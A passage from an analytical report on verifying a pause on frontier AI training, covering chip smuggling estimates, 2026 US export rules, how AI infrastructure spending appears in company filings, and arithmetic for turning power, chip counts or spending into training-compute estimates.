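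If each server cost $400,000, the middle of the range that SemiAnalysis found in Southeast Asian trade data, the gap would represent 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips at eight per server. That is about a seventh of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in those two years. Adding it to Epoch AI's total could count the same hardware twice, because the missing Megaspeed chips were also in Malaysia.

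Epoch AI published this analysis in September 2026, almost nine months after the period it covers. The two customs offices each had half the evidence and could have compared their records far sooner, but neither had much reason to.

### New rules and the December hearings

The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also requires licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so the big American cloud companies can keep building there.

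The change gives officials information about the buyer before the chips ship, which the Los Angeles paperwork did not. The same rule requires exporters and data centers to check whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. This check might have caught Megaspeed, whose ownership moved to a new Singaporean company three weeks after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. However, officials decide on a license once, before shipment, and the Super Micro servers allegedly disappeared after delivery.

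Some of the duties continue after the sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when a data center starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after receiving its chips. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Smugglers may move to countries that aren't on the list, but the Commerce secretary can add more countries, and those that tolerate evasion could face trade penalties under the rule.

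Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, twice in early December, first for more than 11 hours behind closed doors in the House and then publicly in the Senate. He told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Republican committee chair said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling and accused him of willful blindness (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

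Huang blamed the complex supply chain between Nvidia and the final user, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The supply chain is complex, but that only partly excuses Nvidia, because it had certified its customer Megaspeed as a cloud provider and could catalog Megaspeed's equipment.

McGuire thought the most important question at the hearings was how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and Huang couldn't or wouldn't answer it. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data center. A treaty verifier would want roughly this list at the start. Nvidia, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department have so far not produced it in public, despite an investigation that began in 2024.

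McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year that would strengthen export controls. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Neither would by itself make the count of chips already abroad more accurate. McGuire also points out a loophole in the November rule, which still lets American suppliers sell chips to Chinese companies inside the United States without a license.

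### What would be different under a treaty

Smuggling cases are an imperfect guide to how well chips could be tracked under a treaty, because China never agreed to American export controls. A Chinese company that buys restricted chips can install them openly and advertise any left over, and Chinese police have no reason to help an American investigator. If China joined an agreement that required it to declare its chips, undeclared chips would become illegal in China too. Chinese customs could then share its records of trade with Malaysia, preferably with serial numbers, and utilities could report unexplained electricity demand.

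A treaty would also remove some of the evidence that exists now. Reporters have learned about the gray market partly because its sellers advertise. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. If selling those chips became a crime in China, sellers would probably stop advertising before they stopped selling. Epoch AI's resale model would then have very little data to draw on.

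Tracking chips is much harder if the receiving government is cheating. It could leave chips out of its customs records or tell a state-owned utility to keep quiet. The smuggling cases don't show how well a verifier would do against such a government, because the alleged smugglers were private companies and individuals who had to deal with banks, shippers and foreign officials. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Epoch AI's 25% detection rate to a government program.

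Past smuggling would also complicate the starting inventory. Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e is enough for one and a half to eight of the hypothetical sites. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so few of them may be in clusters that large. But a verifier would have to rely heavily on Chinese owners to declare hardware exported in violation of American law, which they would be unwise to do without some promise of immunity.

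The legal standard would have to change too. Proving who moved the chips and what they knew can take a prosecutor years, but a verifier needs to know only that 50,000 GPUs are missing without explanation. The closest American equivalent to that lower standard is the Entity List, which requires a significant risk rather than proof. Even so, Commerce took 17 months after the inspection to list Megaspeed, far longer than a typical frontier training run. Under a pause, if the owner couldn't produce the missing chips within days or weeks, the verifier would have to treat their absence as a violation.

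## Reading AI investment from company filings and financing deals

Megaspeed was privately owned, so few outsiders could see that it had $5.7 million in cash when it began buying billions of dollars of chips. But the companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity are listed on American stock exchanges and have to publish accounts every quarter. These accounts let outsiders tell fairly well how much infrastructure the companies have bought or promised to buy, though it is much harder to tell where it is or what it does.

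### From promise to working equipment

A data center appears in its owner's accounts in stages. It often starts as a purchase commitment, a signed contract to buy something later, such as servers or electricity. The company may also lease a building that the landlord hasn't finished. Until the other side delivers, American accounting rules keep these promises off the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, and they appear only in footnotes and commentary. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building. A lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 therefore stays in a footnote for three years.

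Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Companies list unfinished projects as construction in progress, or as assets not yet in service. Once a project is ready to use, they begin to depreciate it, charging part of its cost against profit in each year of its expected life.

A lease that covers most of a building's expected life works much like a purchase. Accountants usually treat it as a finance lease, and some companies include it in their capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, and companies leave it out of capex.

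Cloud companies also report their remaining performance obligations, or backlog. This is the value of signed customer contracts for services they haven't yet provided.

### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet, Google's parent company, filed its report for July to September on October 28, 2026. The figures below come from Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026) and two articles by Luis Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

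| Item | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $924.4 billion | Future purchases of equipment, production capacity, energy and video rights |
| Leases not yet begun | $130.5 billion | Mostly data centers and energy, starting between 2026 and 2031 |
| Guarantees | $98.5 billion | Other companies' data centers and power equipment, if those companies or their tenants don't pay |
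| Capex in the quarter | $51.4 billion | Servers, networks, land and buildings |
| Assets not yet in service | $145.3 billion | Projects still in construction or assembly |
| Inventory | $13.3 billion | TPU systems for sale, along with phones and other devices |
| Depreciation in the quarter | $8.4 billion | Property and equipment already in use |
| Backlog | $567.7 billion | Customer contracts, almost all for Google Cloud |

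Capex was 114% higher than a year earlier, but depreciation rose only 49%. Much of the new spending hasn't yet become working equipment. The unfinished assets are worth more than the $132 billion Alphabet spent on capex in the first nine months of the year. Treating this year's capex as this year's computing capacity would count that capacity far too early.

Alphabet also reports that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networks and 35% to data centers (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That puts servers and networks at about $33 billion at most for the quarter. Some of those servers presumably run search and YouTube, and Alphabet doesn't give a figure for AI chips alone.

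Google now sells complete TPU systems to customers, and it counts the chips it makes for sale as inventory rather than capex, so they are easy to overlook. Its inventory was only $2.4 billion at the end of 2025. Once sold, the chips will appear in the customers' accounts, which may not be public.

### The largest companies together

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined forecasts for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, for a maximum of $828 billion. SpaceX's figure presumably also includes rockets and satellites.

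Lease commitments are growing even faster. Sean counts about $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. In February, Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion for the same five companies, including leases already running. Alphabet's figure was $42.6 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and it has tripled in a year.

Purchase commitments can't simply be added together across companies, because companies count them differently. When a contract's price or quantity can change, Alphabet counts the maximum, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Microsoft gives no total in its latest quarterly report.

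### What the totals hide

Accounting changes can move reported capex by billions of dollars without changing what a company builds. In mid-2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole expected life and now covers three-fifths of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases count as operating leases. The company's capex forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion, but btw.media points out that its investment plans didn't change. An analyst could easily have mistaken the lower forecast for a slowdown in investment.

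Payment dates can make computing capacity seem to arrive earlier or later than it does. A company pays for a building long before the servers inside it run, but it may receive a shipment of chips weeks before it pays the supplier.

Adding up different companies' figures can also count the same chips several times. Meta has $454.5 billion of contractual commitments, largely for computing that it will rent from cloud companies. The same contracts belong in those companies' backlogs, and the chips that serve them will appear in some company's capex. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, so Google is on both sides of that deal. A careful analyst would count chips at only one stage, such as equipment in service.

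None of these items separates training from inference, but executives sometimes volunteer the information. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2026, management said that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Satellite images cannot show this. But Alphabet had reason to tell its investors, and a company breaking a pause would keep quiet.

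### Meta's Hyperion deal

Hyperion is a huge data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced that the campus would belong to a joint venture between itself and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The money comes through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to finance one project and whose debts are legally separate from those of its backers. An outsider has to combine several sources to work out each party's role.

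| Question | Answer | Where an outsider can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Who borrows? | The financing vehicle, with about $27 billion of debt and $2.5 billion of equity | A Bloomberg report, reposted by invest24 |
| Who owns the campus? | The joint venture, in which Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20% | Meta's announcement |
| Who leases it? | Meta, with payments starting in 2029 | Meta's disclosures, as summarized by Fitzgerald |
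| How much will Meta pay? | No separate figure | The footnote total for all of Meta's leases not yet begun, $355.7 billion |
| Who buys the chips? | Probably Meta, since the $27 billion was for buildings, power, cooling and network connections | Meta's capex, again only as a total |

Meta doesn't borrow the $27 billion itself, so the debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet. Meta raised its investment in the campus to more than $50 billion in July 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*.

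The same month, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The two ventures are together expected to cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest a fifth. About $33 billion of construction will therefore never appear in Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether Meta's own share will appear there.

Neither deal is secret, and anyone can photograph the sites. But a verifier who assumes that company totals include everything the company will use would miss some of it. In some ways these deals make hiding harder, because lenders who put up $27 billion want evidence that the buildings exist, and they have their own copies of the contracts.

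### Suppliers' contracts with AI developers

OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity, so some of the best public evidence about that capacity is in other companies' accounts. In late 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to a VectorShift summary. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $392 billion at the time, and Microsoft (2026) reported that it had reached $627 billion by March 2026. OpenAI's contract probably explains much of the rise, though Microsoft has many other customers.

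CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has disclosed more detail because it borrows through delayed draw term loans, which it can take in stages as it buys equipment. In *CoreWeave* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors found that specific customer contracts secure every such loan the company has filed. One of the loan agreements names OpenAI. Under another, lenders reportedly advance 90% against contracts with Microsoft but only 75% against contracts with OpenAI, presumably because they think OpenAI is less certain to pay.

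This evidence has two gaps. First, CoreWeave removed the customers' names from its two latest filed loan agreements, although the press reported that Meta's contracts secure one of them, an $8.5 billion loan. A regulator could demand the full text. Second, a signed contract is good evidence of how much computing a developer expects to have, but it doesn't prove that the chips are running. The customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering, and data centers are often late, so verifying how much computing the developer has received requires delivery records and invoices.

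### What private developers disclose

Outsiders can learn much more about a developer when it offers shares to the public. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, did so in 2026. By the end of June, Alphabet (2026) could value its $94 billion stake in SpaceX at market prices. SpaceX's offering documents also provided the power figure for Colossus 2 mentioned earlier, and the company now regularly reports its capex to investors.

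The public still learns about OpenAI's finances mainly from press reports, which can be badly wrong. In September 2026, several outlets reported annualized revenue (latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the real figure was $20 billion lower. The larger figure included the full value of sales through partners, not just OpenAI's share. Anthropic counts its partner sales in full, so the two companies' published figures were never directly comparable. Both methods can be honest, but nobody had audited the $70 billion figure. Anyone who estimated OpenAI's computing budget as a fixed share of that figure would have overestimated it by 40%.

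Even an accurate computing budget wouldn't show how much went into training a particular model. The most useful published breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest paid for experiments. By 2025, as noted earlier, inference took about half of the company's computing spending.

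These proportions matter for the wording of a pause. A limit on individual large runs would affect only a small part of a developer's computing budget, so the company's total spending would be nearly the same whether it complied or not. A ban on all training and research would free up a large share of the budget, and a company that kept paying for the same amount of computing would have to explain how it was using it.

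### China and government money

Chinese technology companies disclose less, and some disclose nothing. Alibaba is listed in New York, but as a foreign company it doesn't file the detailed quarterly report required of Alphabet. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Alphabet now spends nearly as much in a quarter. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is a major buyer of AI chips, isn't listed on any stock exchange. Huawei isn't either, though it publishes an annual report.

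State funds are harder to follow. China's third national semiconductor fund appeared in the country's company registry in 2024 with 344 billion yuan of capital, about $47 billion. Outsiders could see the fund's size and shareholders, but not a running list of its purchases. The money is meant for the chip industry, so it would affect China's chip production in a few years more than its current supply of chips. Local governments can also subsidize data centers with cheap land or electricity, and this support may never appear as AI spending.

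Some spending in the United States is hidden too. Its public companies are unusually open, but its intelligence agencies have secret budgets. Under a treaty that relied on company accounts, China would learn much more about Amazon than the United States would about ByteDance, and neither would learn much about the other's military.

### What money could show during a pause

A forbidden run on existing chips would be almost invisible in a company's accounts. The servers and networks at the hypothetical site with 200,000 H100e would cost about $4.5 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Spread over six years, the life Alphabet expects of its servers, depreciation would be about $75 million for the five weeks needed to train a model the size of Grok 4. Alphabet's total quarterly depreciation is more than a hundred times as large. The company would record the same $75 million if the chips sat idle. The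 main extra cost of the run would be electricity, roughly $17 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

Accounts are more useful for noticing that someone is building new capacity. The whole hypothetical site would cost $6.6 billion, or 13% of Alphabet's third-quarter capex. An auditor could ask about spending of that size, but it would not stand out in a published total. Anyone examining the accounts of a company like Megaspeed could not miss it, so financial checks work best on such companies, even though they publish the least.

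The delay depends on the document.

| Record | Typical delay | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| American company's report of a major new contract | Up to four business days | A large lease, loan or supply agreement |
| Quarterly report | 28 days after the quarter ended, in Alphabet's latest case | Company-wide spending and promises |
| Annual report | Up to 60 days after the year ends, for large American companies | Audited totals |
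| Supplier's invoice or lender's file | Days, for a verifier with legal access | Particular equipment, its buyer and often its address |

If Alphabet had bought chips on July 1, its published accounts would first have reflected the purchase 17 weeks later, by which time a typical frontier training run could have finished. Companies sometimes disclose future commitments sooner. Meta had $279 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of June 2026, and it signed about $68 billion more in July, according to btw.media. The July leases account for most of the increase in that total to $355.7 billion in September.

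Footnotes like Meta's could be quite informative during a long pause. A company that expected the pause to last would have little reason to sign more leases for training sites, so a sharp rise in lease commitments would suggest that it expected the pause to end or planned to ignore it. But if inference remained legal, the company could say that it was preparing to serve more customers, which might well be true. The footnotes wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation was correct. Microsoft, for example, doesn't disclose the locations, landlords or power capacity behind its leases, according to btw.media.

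A fall in spending would also be weak evidence of compliance. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, though nobody had agreed to slow down. During a pause, companies might report canceled orders and write down the value of half-built data centers. Such losses would be more convincing than a lower forecast because they are expensive to fake, but they would provide no information about the chips already installed.

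A verifier could learn much more from the records behind the accounts. Auditors can compare invoices with deliveries and visit sites to check that equipment exists. Lenders who accept chips as collateral have good reason to keep a list of them. If an agreement gave inspectors access to these records, they could trace a payment to a shipment and then to a building, as investigators did too late with Megaspeed. Executives at a listed company who hid a multibillion-dollar data center from its auditors would also risk prosecution for fraud, and someone in the finance department would probably know about the deception.

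Tracking investment through filings and financing deals would not work well if a government paid for a site from a secret budget. The site would have no outside shareholders to inform, and its auditors would answer to the same government.

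## Turning power, chip counts or spending into training compute

A site built with secret money would still need power and chips. An outsider who knows roughly how much it has of either can estimate the largest training run it could support. The calculation is one multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable for a developer, which has records of all four inputs, but an outsider usually has to estimate every one.

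Epoch AI estimates that the 170 MW of IT power at Huawei's Horinger campus supported 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

### Three ways to estimate capacity

An analyst who starts from power, usually estimated from the cooling equipment, divides it by the power that each chip needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

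The two overheads account for the power used by other hardware inside the servers and around them. Epoch AI works out the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, based on a recent Nvidia system. Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by 1.74 leaves about 98 MW for the chips themselves. To convert this to computing capacity, Epoch AI has to assume which chips are installed there, in this case Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

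An analyst who already knows the number and model of the chips can skip that step:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of each ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Horinger's chips have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, or 81,000 H100e. This conversion is easy to get wrong by a factor of two, because Nvidia's data sheets normally list a doubled speed that applies only when half of a model's parameters are set to zero.

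The third route starts from money:

IT power in gigawatts = capital cost ÷ $38 billion

For Horinger, a cost of $6.4 billion gives 168 MW. Epoch AI calculated that cost from the site's power, so the result does not confirm the 170 MW. An independent spending figure would be more useful, but the estimate would still be imprecise. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site, regardless of chip type or location, and acknowledges that real costs vary a lot with local wages and negotiated chip prices. If the analyst knows only what the owner spent on servers and networks, the divisor is $26 billion instead.

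If a developer rents its chips rather than building data centers, an analyst can divide its spending by the hourly price of a chip to estimate how many chip-hours it bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this method to check its estimate of the compute available to OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, a chip with the same peak speed as an H100. At those prices, $16 billion would rent between 610,000 and 1.2 million chips for the whole year. OpenAI has also disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI converts to 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. The two methods are consistent, since the average for 2025 should lie between these two power-based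 figures, as the rental estimate does.

### The largest run Horinger could support

Suppose Huawei used the entire campus for one training run lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

1.6 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about the size of Grok 4. The next table varies the inputs one at a time and then together. The range for power is Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, and computing capacity is assumed to change in proportion to power. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization for large runs.

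| Input varied | Range | Resulting training compute, FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 to 238 MW | 3.6 × 10^26 to 7.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 3.7 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| Duration | 60 to 180 days | 3.3 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.0 |
| All three | As above | 1.8 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 | 9.8 |

Duration contributes the most uncertainty to the estimate of training compute. A better satellite image would narrow the range for power but not for duration, because nothing outside the building shows when a run starts or ends.

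The bottom row is a worst case, since all three inputs would have to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors were independent, high values would often offset low ones. The usual way to combine independent errors in a product is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root. This gives a range of about 2.8 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27, or a factor of two either side of the middle. Duration accounts for nearly two-thirds of the sum of squares.

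The narrower range suits a researcher estimating the probable size of an ordinary run at Horinger. A verifier should use the wider one, because duration is the developer's choice rather than a measurement error. A developer trying to get as much training as possible out of a site would choose a long run and work hard on utilization.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest omission is probably the type of chip. If Horinger's 170 MW supplied the 1,000-watt chips of the hypothetical site, each worth 2 H100e, the campus would have about 195,000 H100e instead of 81,000. This 2.4-fold difference is larger than the whole range due to power. Pilz and colleagues found that the operations per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold each year, so misjudging the chips' age by two years changes the result 1.8-fold. This problem remains even when the power is known exactly. Epoch AI had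 OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and its 90% interval for the computing capacity still runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

Assuming the wrong number format can cause another twofold error. H100e figures use 8-bit speeds, and chips typically run about half as fast with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8 bits. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 16 bits was still the standard among publicly described runs. Denain and Wu found only one model trained with 8-bit numbers in their sample from two Chinese companies. If Huawei trained with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the 16-bit peak, the Horinger estimate would fall to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An agreement would also have to specify how to count operations in different formats. The European Commission counts them all equally, so a developer that switched from 16 to 8 bits could reach a limit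 in about half the time on the same chips.

Halls may be partly empty. If every rack at Horinger were full, instead of the 76% that Epoch AI assumes, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e, and the estimate of the run's training compute would rise by about a third.

A site may also have several tenants. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Colossus data center (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Crediting all of Colossus 2 to xAI would have overestimated the largest run xAI could carry out there and missed capacity that Anthropic could use.

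Developers rarely devote a whole site to one training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with their spending on the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
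| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Assuming that all research and development computing went to final runs would overestimate those runs by a factor of 4 to 10. This range comes from a small sample of three companies and is based on shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

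In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs used roughly 7% of its total computing budget, which includes inference. If Huawei divided Horinger's capacity the same way, a full year at 40% utilization would provide about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for all its final runs combined, less than a third of what the campus could put into a single run in 90 days.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

In reinforcement learning, the model has to make new attempts at its tasks after every update, so it generates much of its own training data. Developers generate these attempts, called rollouts, with the same software they use to serve customers (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

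Whether this stage is mostly inference depends on whether we measure time or operations. When each update waits for the rollouts to finish, they take a large part of the time. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% and 58% in their own tests, and cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, rising above 95% when the answers could be longer.

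Rollouts account for a much smaller share of the operations. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, according to the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Rollouts therefore make up about a quarter of the arithmetic. (Some methods also have a second model read every token, which adds another two operations per parameter.)

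The shares differ because generation is slow. A model has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Chips that finish a short answer may also sit idle until the longest one in the batch is done. As a result, utilization is much lower than in the first stage of training. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the actual figure. At 10% utilization, 90 days at Horinger would produce only 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

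This uncertainty can affect estimates of a model's total training compute. Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, more than twice the chip time of the model's main training stage. At 5% to 20% utilization, the reinforcement learning would have used 3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 1% it would have used 6 × 10^23. The main stage used about 3 × 10^24. So even for a model with an unusually detailed report, an outsider can't easily tell which stage used more compute, or whether the total passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

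The answer also depends on what counts as training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. This rule seems to cover rollouts too, including those that teach the model nothing. Gholipour and colleagues explain that in a common method, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts on one task if they all get the same score. But the guidelines exempt failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. Two developers could therefore run identical clusters for the same time and correctly report quite different totals.

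### Comparing estimates with disclosed runs

Developers who publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from make a second calculation possible:

Training compute = 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

As above, the six operations are two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. For regulation, Erben and colleagues recommend counting chips, because this works with any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. The two methods usually agree within a factor of two.

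Erben and colleagues calculate in this way that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and they report that Meta used 16,384 H100s. An outsider who knew only the number of chips, and assumed 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization and 90 days of training, would estimate 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a third too high, which is good for an estimate based on so little information. If the outsider had assumed 8-bit speeds instead, the estimate would have been 2.7 times the calculated figure.

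The same assumptions work much less well for two other models. For the small language model in *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers published total chip time, so utilization is the only input left to guess.

| Model and stage | What the outsider knows | Estimate, FLOP | Disclosed or calculated, FLOP | Estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 times |
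| EngGPT2, first stage | 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
| Beam, main stage | 6,144 GB300s | 4.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13 times |

The EngGPT2 estimate is too high because the run achieved 21% utilization, not 40%. For Beam, most of the error comes from duration, since the stage lasted 22 days instead of 90. Its average utilization of 18% explains about another factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.4 is the difference between two ways of counting operations. Reflection's chips, running at 18% of their peak for 22 days, would have performed 4.7 × 10^24 operations, but the parameters and tokens given in the *Beam Model Technical Report* imply only 3.3 × 10^24. The formula that uses parameters and tokens leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but this omission made a difference of only 6% for Llama, so it may not explain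 the whole gap.

These cases suggest that a utilization range of 30% to 50% is too optimistic. EngGPT2 and Beam both fall below it, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30%, the bottom of the range, on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The 30% figure is the most relevant to Horinger, and using it would lower the central estimate to 3.7 × 10^26. But none of these runs is at today's frontier, and a company spending billions on a run has more reason to improve its utilization.

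Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues list with 200,000 chips, 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware, can be used to check the earlier step, from power or money to chips. Each chip draws about 700 watts. A second *Estimation* page from Epoch AI, for its database of chip clusters, multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 for other hardware and by a PUE that averaged 1.14 for specialized AI sites in 2023. At 300 MW, this gives 207,000 chips. Epoch AI's newer method adds a separate 14% for equipment outside the servers and normally assumes a PUE of 1.4 for a company like xAI, which gives only 148,000 chips, 26% below the listed count. The two estimates differ only because of their assumptions about overheads.

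The first result is less impressive than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues often calculated a site's power from its chips using the same formula. However, the Memphis utility's figures independently support a total of about 300 MW.

Estimates based on spending have a wider range. In its clusters database, Epoch AI estimates that all the hardware in a cluster costs about 1.7 times the list price of its chips, after a discount for large buyers. At the reported H100 prices of $20,000 to $40,000, $7 billion would buy 102,000 to 204,000 chips.

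Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training compute they know. They don't need to find the chips, but they do need access to the model, which a developer that had trained it secretly would have no reason to provide. Epoch AI's training compute estimates for individual models have a 90% margin of error of a factor of 3, 10 or 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports, has the widest margin.

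### Capacity as an upper bound

Nearly all the errors in the disclosed cases are overestimates, because real runs are shorter and less efficient than assumed and share their chips with other work. Capacity can also grow while training runs shrink. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, so an analyst watching only the data centers would have expected GPT-5, released that August, to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that it took less.

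The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the training compute a site could perform, which may be more than it actually performed. The bound's accuracy depends on its inputs. For Horinger, 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP is a sensible maximum if the chips are Huawei's, but with the faster chips of the hypothetical site it would be 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The bound also covers only this one campus, not all the compute Huawei could use.

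How useful the bound is depends on the limit. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the highest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list, the range for Horinger extends both below and above the ceiling, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the campus was able to break the rule within six months. Under a ceiling of 10^25, even the lowest estimate is 18 times the ceiling. The campus could clearly break that rule, and a verifier would need evidence from inside to know whether it had.

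## How a pause on training would be verified

Outsiders usually can't collect evidence inside a data center without consent from its owner or government, so a pause agreement must provide for that access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a full design for such an agreement. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades.

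The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones don't. Developers can keep running existing models but can't add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them. The United States and China lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each has a veto, and a technical body does the daily work.

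Each side would need to know that the other has declared all its large stocks of chips, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that monitored chips are not used for forbidden training. Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would give little assurance if a rival had another 100,000 undeclared chips.

### Declaring and consolidating existing chips

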